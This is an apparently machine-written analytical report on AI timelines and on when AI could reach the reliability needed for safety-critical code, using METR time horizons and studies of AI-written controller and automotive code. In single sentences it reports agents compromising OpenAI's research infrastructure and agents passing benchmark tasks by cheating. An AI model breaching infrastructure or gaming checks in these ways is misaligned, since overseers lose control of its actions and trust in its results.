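In spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30% (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research, 2026). He and Cotra also forecast a weaker milestone they call parity, when a company would be better off losing all the people in its AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031, while Cotra's median was early 2030. Both estimates came before METR's assessment.

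OpenAI has set a goal rather than given a probability. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an intern on schedule, and that it expected a researcher by March 2028. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under direction, whereas the researcher, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions. OpenAI's figures show that the agents still needed direction. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

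Karpathy gave one of the longer forecasts, telling Patel in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was still a decade away. AGI is broader than coding, so this doesn't directly contradict an earlier date for an Automated Coder. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and also has a section on the many people who remain sceptical.

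| Date of forecast | Source | Milestone | Date or probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland and Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | Medians: Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 | Time horizons, benchmarks and judgement |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 | Judgement from experience |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | Model using time horizons |
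| Spring 2026 | Redwood Research | Parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 | Judgement from tests of AI agents |
| April 2026 | AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Same model, with faster trends |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Automated Coder | May 2028 on Kokotajlo's inputs; Halstead 60% by January 2030 | Coding uplift for the first; uplift, revenue, time horizons and judgement for the second |
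| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company goal |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Extrapolation from METR's estimate and Anthropic's data |

### How the forecasts have done so far

None of these milestones has clearly been reached, so it is too early to tell how accurate the median forecasts are. In their many smaller predictions, forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

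Through 2025, AI progress was slower than the boldest forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared measurable progress with the AI 2027 scenario and found it moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, progress expected to take two years takes about three. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to 75%. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, but in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that it had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical trend on one measure, without any very large jump.

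In 2026, by contrast, Cotra's forecasts underestimated AI progress. In January, Cotra had chosen two tasks in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of being able to do one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for the other. In August, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. AI systems had already solved every problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, a task on which Cotra expected poor reliability and judgement to be serious handicaps.

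Greenblatt was also too cautious. He expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long when the results were easy to check, but the factor turned out to be around 20. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The most striking reversal was in estimates of how much AI research has sped up. In August, the AI Futures Project put this speedup much further behind the *AI 2027* scenario than other measures. In November, after METR's report, the group put it five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate changed because the forecasters had been relying on poor evidence and then received better evidence from inside one company, not because progress changed that much in three months.

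Another forecast that will soon be tested is Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, which Greenblatt takes to include nearly complete automation of AI research. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected the prediction to be proved wrong by mid-2027.

The record gives no good reason to move the current dates earlier or later, but it does suggest being wary of any single year, since Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved by more than a year between December and April alone.

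### Why the dates don't carry over to safety-critical code

None of these milestones is specific to the software in aircraft, cars, medical devices or reactors. An AI company reaches the Automated Coder milestone when AI is worth more to it than its human programmers are. AI could reach that milestone by being fast, even if it left serious faults more often than people do. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that a superhuman coder would need to succeed on only about 80% of long tasks, which is less than one nine (90%).

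That can be enough for an AI company. If an agent works 30 times as fast as an engineer but fails one task in five, and tests reveal every failure, the company can rerun the failed tasks and still get 24 times as much finished work. Most faults in research code waste an experiment or take an afternoon to repair. Some are more serious, such as a mistake in a large training run, but even those rarely injure anyone. If tests on a brake controller miss a fault, it may go unnoticed until it causes a crash.

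Ease of checking also explains much of the recent progress. Greenblatt describes agents that write their own tests and then spend a very long time improving the program against them, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. He found that this works much less well for concurrent software, in which several parts run at once. The Therac-25's fatal fault at Tyler was a concurrency fault. METR's estimate has a similar limit, since much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

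Specialised knowledge may add some delay. In their 2025 forecast, Lifland allowed 1.7 months and Jurkovic two weeks for AI to learn the skills particular to AI companies' own projects. They expected this to be quick because those projects resemble tasks that AI had already practised. An engineer's reasons for a thirty-year-old design decision in an aircraft are much less likely to be in any training data. These forecasts include no estimate of how long AI would need to learn that kind of knowledge, and a few weeks is probably too short.

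Greenblatt and Cotra also forecast a broader milestone that is more relevant to safety-critical code, when AI will match humans across the industries that supply AI, including manufacturing, construction and energy research. Greenblatt also included military work. His median was late 2034 and Cotra's was mid-2032, two to four years after their medians for AI research. Matching humans across a whole industry still wouldn't show that AI was reliable in that industry's most dangerous jobs.

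The AI Futures Project's broadest milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, presumably including writing flight-control software. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If they are right, AI could be able to write safety-critical code soon after it automates coding at AI companies, and fields would differ mostly in how long it takes to demonstrate this and gain acceptance. But they inferred the date from the pace of AI research, without evidence about the software in brakes or drug pumps.

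AI could also take on some safety-critical work before an Automated Coder exists. It can already produce verified code for small programs with written requirements, such as Wei and colleagues' robot controllers. Replacing an AI company's programmers also requires handling large, vaguely described projects, which AI may master later. AI could therefore master safety-critical code either before or after the date forecast for an Automated Coder.

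The AI Futures dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but even AI companies don't always work that way. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Makers of aircraft and medical devices routinely have to wait for evidence and approval, so a forecast that leaves out deliberate delay fits their work especially badly.

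## How much later does a forecast fall when the required reliability rises?

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder, but they required it to succeed on only about 80% of long tasks. To apply a forecast like theirs to brake software, we need to know how many months each extra nine of reliability adds, such as going from 99% to 99.9%. We can estimate this from time horizons, which show how an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer and how quickly that is changing.

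### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Tasks typically get about four human attempts each, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

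An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

When a model's 50% horizon is two hours, its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can still be far from 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. An engineer who could tell these groups apart in advance could already rely on the model for the first group.

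### The newest horizons

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The new set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human completion times for only five of them. New models soon became too capable for the set to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

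METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

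The models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's January figures were 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between the last two.

### A constant chance of failure

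In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human time. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If its 50% horizon is one hour, it completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. In general its success rate is 2^(−t/h), so the longest task it completes with probability q is

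t = h × ln(1/q) / ln 2.

For 99% success this is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and for 99.9% it is 1/693.

We can turn these fractions into a delay by keeping the task fixed and letting the agent improve. An agent completes half of all eight-hour tasks when its 50% horizon reaches eight hours. It completes 99% of them when its 50% horizon is 69 times as long, about 14 working weeks. That increase takes 6.1 doublings (log₂ 69), or 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Reaching 99.9% takes 9.4 doublings, or 34 months.

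Each additional nine of reliability requires 3.3 more doublings of the horizon, which delays the forecast by almost exactly a year. This resembles Karpathy's "march of nines", but here each nine takes the same time because horizons grow exponentially, regardless of how much work that growth requires.

Raising the required reliability delays a forecast less if it already assumes 80% success rather than 50%. In Ord's model, the 80% date comes six months after the 50% date, so a forecast that starts at 80%, like Lifland and Jurkovic's, would fall 16 months later for 99% and 28 months later for 99.9%.

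### A curve through two measured points

The logistic curve doesn't assume a constant chance of failure, and two measured horizons are enough to fix its slope. Rearranging the formula gives

t = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β), where β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR measured GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. These figures give a β of 0.81. On this curve, the 99% horizon is 1/281 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/4,800 of it. The lags are 29 and 44 months respectively, longer than in Ord's model.

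The lags are much shorter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 17 and 26 months. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that METR's horizons for this model were about 55 and 20 minutes, which are closer together and so make the curve steeper.

Other researchers have fitted Weibull curves, which allow the chance of failure to rise or fall steadily during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found a shape parameter between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. A shape of 1 gives Ord's model, and the lag is inversely proportional to the shape.

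| Curve | 80% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 months | 17 months | 26 months |
| Constant chance of failure | 6 months | 22 months | 34 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 7 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| Logistic, GPT-5 | 9 months | 29 months | 44 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 10 months | 37 months | 57 months |

All these lags are measured from the date of 50% success and assume a doubling time of 3.6 months. They are proportional to that doubling time, so Ord's lag of 34 months would be 61 months at the long-run trend's doubling time of 196 days, and 28 months at a doubling time of 89 days.

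The lags are less sensitive to mistakes in the human times. If every time were wrong by the same factor, both horizons would change by that factor and their ratio would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift that large would move the starting date about four months earlier or later.

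Judging by Claude Opus 4.6's results, AI passed 50% success on eight-hour benchmark tasks in early 2026. If 99.9% success takes another 34 to 44 months, AI will reach it on such tasks between the end of 2028 and autumn 2029. If GPT-6 Astra now succeeds on 50% of 40-hour tasks, it would succeed 99.9% of the time on tasks of up to about three and a half minutes in Ord's model, or 30 seconds on a curve with GPT-5's slope.

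### What the curves leave out

Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. Zhao quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that got through the first hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

Zhao shows that METR's curve can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls as it works on a task. Suppose every task has a constant chance of failure per minute, but some tasks are much harder than others. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks it is still working on after an hour are mostly easy ones. The failure rate across all the tasks therefore falls with time, even though it is constant within each task.

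Repeated attempts give some evidence in the other direction. Merlet Echavarría measured the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. If the chance of failure stayed constant throughout each task, the ordinary 50% horizon would be four times that length, however much the tasks differed in difficulty. It was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. In Zhao's model this implies that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on.

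But that reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this by giving two open AI models the same problem at two lengths, with a program checking each step. When he asked for twice as many steps, the models did worse on the first steps, which both versions shared. This happened in all four experiments, and the largest part of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. A long engineering task may therefore be harder than a series of short ones, which would make it harder to predict performance on large avionics projects from small benchmark tasks.

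Within the measured range, we can read the lag off a curve without knowing why success falls as tasks get longer. Beyond that range we need to know why, because curves that fit the data about equally well at 50% and 80% reliability can differ widely at 99.9%.

The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Zhao reports that Moss allowed for tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and that this changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. At current rates, that equals a year of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

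Current 99% horizons probably lie in or near this flat stretch, so a small improvement could lengthen a horizon from two minutes to 30, which would take 14 months on the usual trend. Beyond 30 minutes, progress would slow again. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why the relation between time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. For 99.9% success on an eight-hour task, the required 50% horizon is nearly three working years in Ord's model and about 19 on GPT-5's curve.

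Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that benchmark scores can rank AI systems but can't show how much better one is than another, since a small step in score might be a large step in ability or the reverse. If he is right, a steady doubling time on METR's tasks gives little assurance of steady progress on anything else. The lag calculation would still work for METR's own tasks, where it needs only a trend and a curve, but it would be much weaker evidence about brake software.

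### One failure in a billion hours

Neither Ord's model nor GPT-5's curve gives a meaningful estimate for the 10⁻⁹ that aviation uses. Extrapolating to nine nines of success per task gives about nine years in Ord's model and eleven on GPT-5's curve.

METR measures the share of tasks an agent completes, while the aviation limit applies to dangerous failures per hour of flight. Suppose one task in 1,000 leaves a serious fault, and the conditions that trigger it arise once in a million flight hours. Averaged over all the programs the agent might have written, the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. But an aircraft with the fault has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit. With a different trigger, the same task success rate could lead to a crash on the first flight or no crash at all.

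The two measures also count different mistakes. An agent fails METR's task if it gives up or writes code that won't run, but neither failure would put faulty code in an aircraft. An agent can also pass every automatic test and leave a fault that the tests don't cover.

Faulty benchmark tasks make high success rates impossible to measure. When METR revised its set, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could pass by cheating. If correct answers are marked wrong on 1% of the remaining tasks, a perfect agent scores 99% and cannot reach 99.9%.

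There is also too little data. METR's usual evaluation has about 1,000 runs, which at 99.9% success would produce one failure on average, too few to fit a curve. METR doesn't report even a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but this is a guess from two points that are both below 90%. The guess breaks down quickly for GPT-5, whose curve implies a 99.9% horizon of 1.7 seconds, which is too short for anyone to do a software task.

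### Comparing AI with people at each length

People fail long tasks too. If AI only has to match them, its reliability should be compared with theirs at each task length, rather than with a fixed threshold, to find the length beyond which people are still more reliable.

Zhao reports that Hamilton's shape parameter for people was about 0.37, well below the range for AI. People's success rate therefore falls more slowly than AI's as tasks get longer, so an AI could overtake people on short tasks years before it does on long ones. AI could also match people on a given task well before it reaches 99.9% success, because people might never reach 99.9% themselves.

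Extending the human curve to high reliability also gives implausible results. Someone who completes half of all week-long tasks would have a 99% horizon of about 1.5 seconds, yet engineers do many longer tasks and fail less than 1% of the time. Either the curve has the wrong shape at high reliability, or the failures METR recorded are mostly unrelated to the faults that careful engineers leave.

The second explanation is probably at least partly true. METR's contractors were new to the projects and worked as quickly as they could, so matching them is not enough for safety-critical code. The right comparison would be to give specialists and AI the same tasks from the specialists' field, under the same checks, and count the serious faults each left.

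### Horizons in real work

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR warns that its tasks are self-contained with clear goals, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Figures from OpenAI's own research, published in November 2026, show how large the difference can be.

OpenAI says its agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). A single time horizon for "coding" hides this difference, and one measured on ordinary software could be just as misleading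 if applied to flight-control code.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimates that, for comparable models, the 80% horizon on benchmarks is 33 times the horizon for work at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. He puts the 80% benchmark horizon of the best models available on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's workplace horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes.

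A 33-fold difference in time horizon corresponds to a delay of 18 months at the benchmark's doubling time. Naam thinks the delay is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

He responds to three objections in an addendum. The first concerns his benchmark figures, which he derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than from METR's measurements. The conversion could easily be wrong by a factor of several. But OpenAI's 46% doesn't depend on it, and success on fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks is far short of METR's working week.

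Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't tell whether it is, because Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam criticises the company for not doing so.

One objection to Naam's ratios is that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to score 80% overall. In Ord's model, that alone would make its 80% horizon look 3.7 times too short, and an impossible share of 19.5% would explain the whole factor of 33. That share is high but conceivable for research, where many ideas don't work. Naam's exact ratios therefore depend heavily on the share of impossible tasks, though the difference at 50% success is much harder to explain this way.

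Part of the difference may also come from how METR and OpenAI measure task length. METR uses the time a newcomer to the project would need, and someone who knows the project would need less. OpenAI's researchers presumably go by how long they would take themselves. The mix of tasks may also have changed. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the agents improved.

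A separate test supports Naam's main point. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the ECI, gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI's figures also give a rough estimate of the lag in real work. A logistic curve fitted to success rates of 46% on tasks of about three hours and 80% on tasks of 12 minutes gives a 50% horizon of about two hours. Reliability of 99% would then lag 50% by roughly 41 months, and 99.9% would lag it by 61 months. If this horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, agents would complete half of OpenAI's day-long tasks by mid-2027, 99% by late 2030 and 99.9% by mid-2032. The last date is about three years later than the estimate from benchmarks, and slower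 growth of the kind Naam describes would push it back further.

Those dates are for an agent whose work nobody checks. If checks caught 99% of its failures, an agent that succeeded on 90% of tasks would leave one undetected failure per 1,000 tasks, as many as an unchecked agent that succeeded on 99.9%. On the same curve, agents would reach 90% in early 2029, about three and a half years before they reached 99.9%.

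## How well does AI write and maintain engineering code now?

The forecasts so far rest mostly on ordinary software and research code. Fewer studies have tested AI on the kind of code that runs cars, factory equipment and other machines, and most of them used models well behind the best ones of late 2026. Their scores are therefore better evidence of which mistakes persist than of current error rates.

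The studies count three kinds of fault. Code can break a coding rule, such as the MISRA rules that restrict how engineers use C and C++. It can give the wrong output. Or it can do what its author intended and still be dangerous, because the author missed or misread one of the machine's safety requirements. Automatic checkers find broken rules in seconds and tests find much of the wrong behaviour, but both can fail to detect a missed safety requirement.

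### Coding rules

The violation counts in the 2025 MISRA test, from 13 to 67 per chatbot, make the code look worse than it was. Umer gave one prompt to free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta AI and Copilot, and each wrote a program of 52 to 69 lines. ChatGPT's program had 18 violations, but 12 came from a single line of example data. Only one breach of a mandatory rule was in the checksum routines, and ChatGPT corrected it when Umer quoted the rule. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile.

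Counting violations can also make AI look better than it is. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested a coding assistant by having AI models write 822 functions that engineers at AUMOVIO, an automotive supplier, had already written for production. They counted how often each version broke rules based on automotive standards. In C, the best AI configuration averaged 1.22 violations per function, while the engineers' code averaged 2.45. In C++ the engineers did better, averaging 0.84 against the AI's 1.25. The models were Qwen3-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon Nova Pro, all from 2025 or earlier.

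Zinovyeva and colleagues, of Amazon and AUMOVIO, do not conclude that AI wrote better C. The AI versions checked everything on the spot, such as whether a memory address was valid before using it. Engineers often leave out such a check because another part of the program already guarantees the answer, but a simple pattern checker cannot detect that guarantee. Unnecessary checks take up memory and make the code's running time harder to predict. The researchers also did not compile the functions or test whether they worked.

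Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. Only one said its code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. Slightly more developers named the code-checking function as their most-used tool than named any other, and developers ran it on their own code as well as the AI's.

AI can often fix rule violations by itself, because the checker reports which rule was broken and on which line. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, showed this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model small enough to run on a carmaker's own computers. They had it write an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, and gave it the errors after each failed attempt until the code passed. It needed an average of 16.3 attempts over three runs, including about four for the coding-rule check and eight for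 unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. In a driving simulator, all three versions stayed about ten metres behind the other car and braked within the set limit. This is a respectable result for a weak model, but three simulated runs are far too few to estimate how safe the code is.

A more recent experiment suggests that coding rules are becoming a minor obstacle. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, from May 2026, describes a preliminary trial in which two AI models wrote automotive C modules. Every reported version compiled. One failed because it violated the MISRA coding rules, but the checker also reported violations in the human-written reference version when its analysis included the shared header files.

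### Behaviour under test

Some of the best measurements of how well AI writes engineering code come from programs for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run conveyors, presses and chemical plants. A controller repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs, often many times a second. Each pass is called a scan.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on writing 301 small controller programs, comparing each program's outputs with those of a hidden reference program after every scan. One task was a shift register, which moves a row of four bits along by one place and adds a new bit at the start. GPT-4o's version copied the bits in the wrong order, so the new bit overwrote all four. A later reset hid the mistake, and the program finished with the right outputs.

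The models did much worse on longer programs. When they wrote the code directly, 87% of programs were correct where the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, but 49% were correct where it had more than 80.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) also simulates the machinery, which exposes a different sort of mistake. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, though still within its permitted range, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding the workpiece.

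Both groups tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.5, from 2026:

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Program compiles (Chen and colleagues) | 84% | 97% |
| Program compiles and every output is right | 73% | 84% |
| Share of compiling programs with every output right | 86% | 87% |
| Machine completes an easy task (Kim and colleagues) | 9% | 84% |
| Machine completes a medium task | under 1% | 84% |
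| Machine completes a hard task | 0% | 25% |

On the small programs, nearly all of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 came from more programs compiling. Among programs that compiled, GPT-5.5's were hardly more likely to be correct than GPT-4o's. On tasks with simulated machinery, the improvement was very large, except on the hard tasks, where independent jobs share equipment.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because GPT-4o could already write most short, self-contained programs but could rarely work out when a machine had finished moving. GPT-5.5 usually can. Some of the remaining errors on the short programs may also come from the tasks, since a program had to match the reference exactly even if the written requirement left a detail open. The hard tasks resemble the concurrent software that Greenblatt found agents handle badly.

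The models in both comparisons wrote each program in one attempt, without running it. Agents that can test and repair their work do better. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on five control tasks for a simulated microchip, including controlling a pressure vessel that must vent whenever its door is open. The agent wrote the program and its own tests, ran both, and decided when to submit. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs, GPT-5.4-mini passed eight, and the best model that ran on a single desktop graphics card passed nine.

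A score of 14 out of 15 is a 93% success rate, just over one nine (90%). With only 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 70% to 99%. Even a perfect score would only have shown that the success rate was probably above 80%, which is far weaker evidence than brake software needs.

### Missed and misread safety requirements

A program can complete its task and still violate a safety rule, for example by moving a part while an interlock forbids it. Kim and colleagues therefore counted safety violations separately from task completion. On easy and medium tasks, GPT-5.5's programs committed violations in at most 7% of the runs in each group. On hard tasks, they committed violations in 65% of runs that controlled motion and 32% of runs that handled materials.

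GPT-4o had a lower violation rate on the hard motion tasks, 38%, but completed none of them. A program that barely moves the machine has few chances to move it dangerously, so a low violation rate is weak evidence of safety unless the program also completes the task.

In one of the failures, an AI system misread the task, but its code still passed verification. The machine had to release a workpiece before a sensor could confirm that the next station had received it. The code waited for the confirmation before releasing the workpiece, so the machine stopped forever. The same system had also written the properties for checking the code, and they contained the same mistake. Kim and colleagues tried four methods that added such checks to GPT-5.5, and none improved its performance consistently across the tasks.

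In that case the task description stated the requirement. Unstated requirements are harder still, and the clearest figures on them come from chip design. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026) reports tests of five models from 2026 on writing hardware descriptions that needed security protections the request did not mention. Of the designs DeepSeek-v4-Pro wrote in Verilog, a common hardware language, 76% worked correctly, but only 16% were secure and 8% were both.

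A "self-think" prompt raised the share of secure designs to 58% and the share that passed everything to 41%, although fewer designs functioned correctly. The model could evidently produce many of the protections but left them out unless prompted. Security in a chip differs from safety in a drug pump, but both depend on duties that an experienced engineer takes for granted. A checklist could cover some of these duties with little effort, but it would not help with hazards that nobody has thought of.

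Newer models have therefore reduced some faults far more than others. They write code that compiles, and they handle simple and moderately complex machinery much better than 2024 models did. They probably break fewer coding rules too, though none of these studies repeated Umer's test on a 2026 model. Coordination between jobs remains poor, and the evidence on unstated requirements is worse. García-Carrasco and colleagues put every safety requirement they tested into the written brief, so GPT-5.4's good score shows only that it can follow requirements someone has already found.

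None of these studies tested software for a medical device or an airliner. Researchers have begun to study spacecraft software. *SatMend* (2026) is about AI agents that repair software on satellites that are only intermittently in contact with the ground.

### What maintenance demands

The maintainer of a long-lived program has to find everything a change affects, including other code, hardware timing, tests and safety documents, and keep everything else working as before. The maintainer may also need to know the reasons for earlier design choices and have a processor and compiler that are no longer sold.

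Finding what a change affects is harder than searching for a name. MIT computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama pointed out in *Can AI really code?* (2025) that standard search methods easily miss code that does the same thing but looks different. His co-author Alex Gu added that each company's code has its own conventions, which don't appear in the public code used to train models. Both were describing mid-2025 models, but private code from the 1990s is still absent from public collections.

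The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, shows that software can fail even when nobody changes its code. The rocket reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, the software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4. The backup navigation computer shut down, and the main one, running the same program, failed within a tenth of a second. The main computer then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as real measurements. The engine nozzles swung hard over, and the rocket broke up with four scientific satellites and no crew on board.

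The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the engineers had considered the risk of overflow for Ariane 4. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save processing time, reasoning that those values could never get large enough to overflow. That was true of Ariane 4. But the source code did not record this reasoning, so someone reading it could see that the protection was missing but not that the decision to omit it relied on Ariane 4.

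The calculation that failed also had no purpose at that point in the flight. On Ariane 4, it kept running for a short time after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need it because it prepared for launch differently, but its engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

Ariane 4's old tests would not have caught the Ariane 5 failure, because the software still did everything it had done before. The engineers had to notice that the new rocket would fly a different path. An AI reviewer might well have done better, since it could check every unprotected conversion against that path. But it would have needed the trajectory data, which the project had agreed to leave out of the navigation system's specification.

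### AI building on its own changes

Most coding benchmarks start each task from code that people wrote. In 2026 several groups instead had agents build on code the agents had written earlier, and scores fell sharply.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the development of seven open-source projects as 98 linked pieces of work. Twelve leading models scored above 80% on isolated tasks, but the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38% when each task built on the last. The agents kept adding new features at a steady rate but failed to keep the old ones working, and errors accumulated faster than the agents could repair them.

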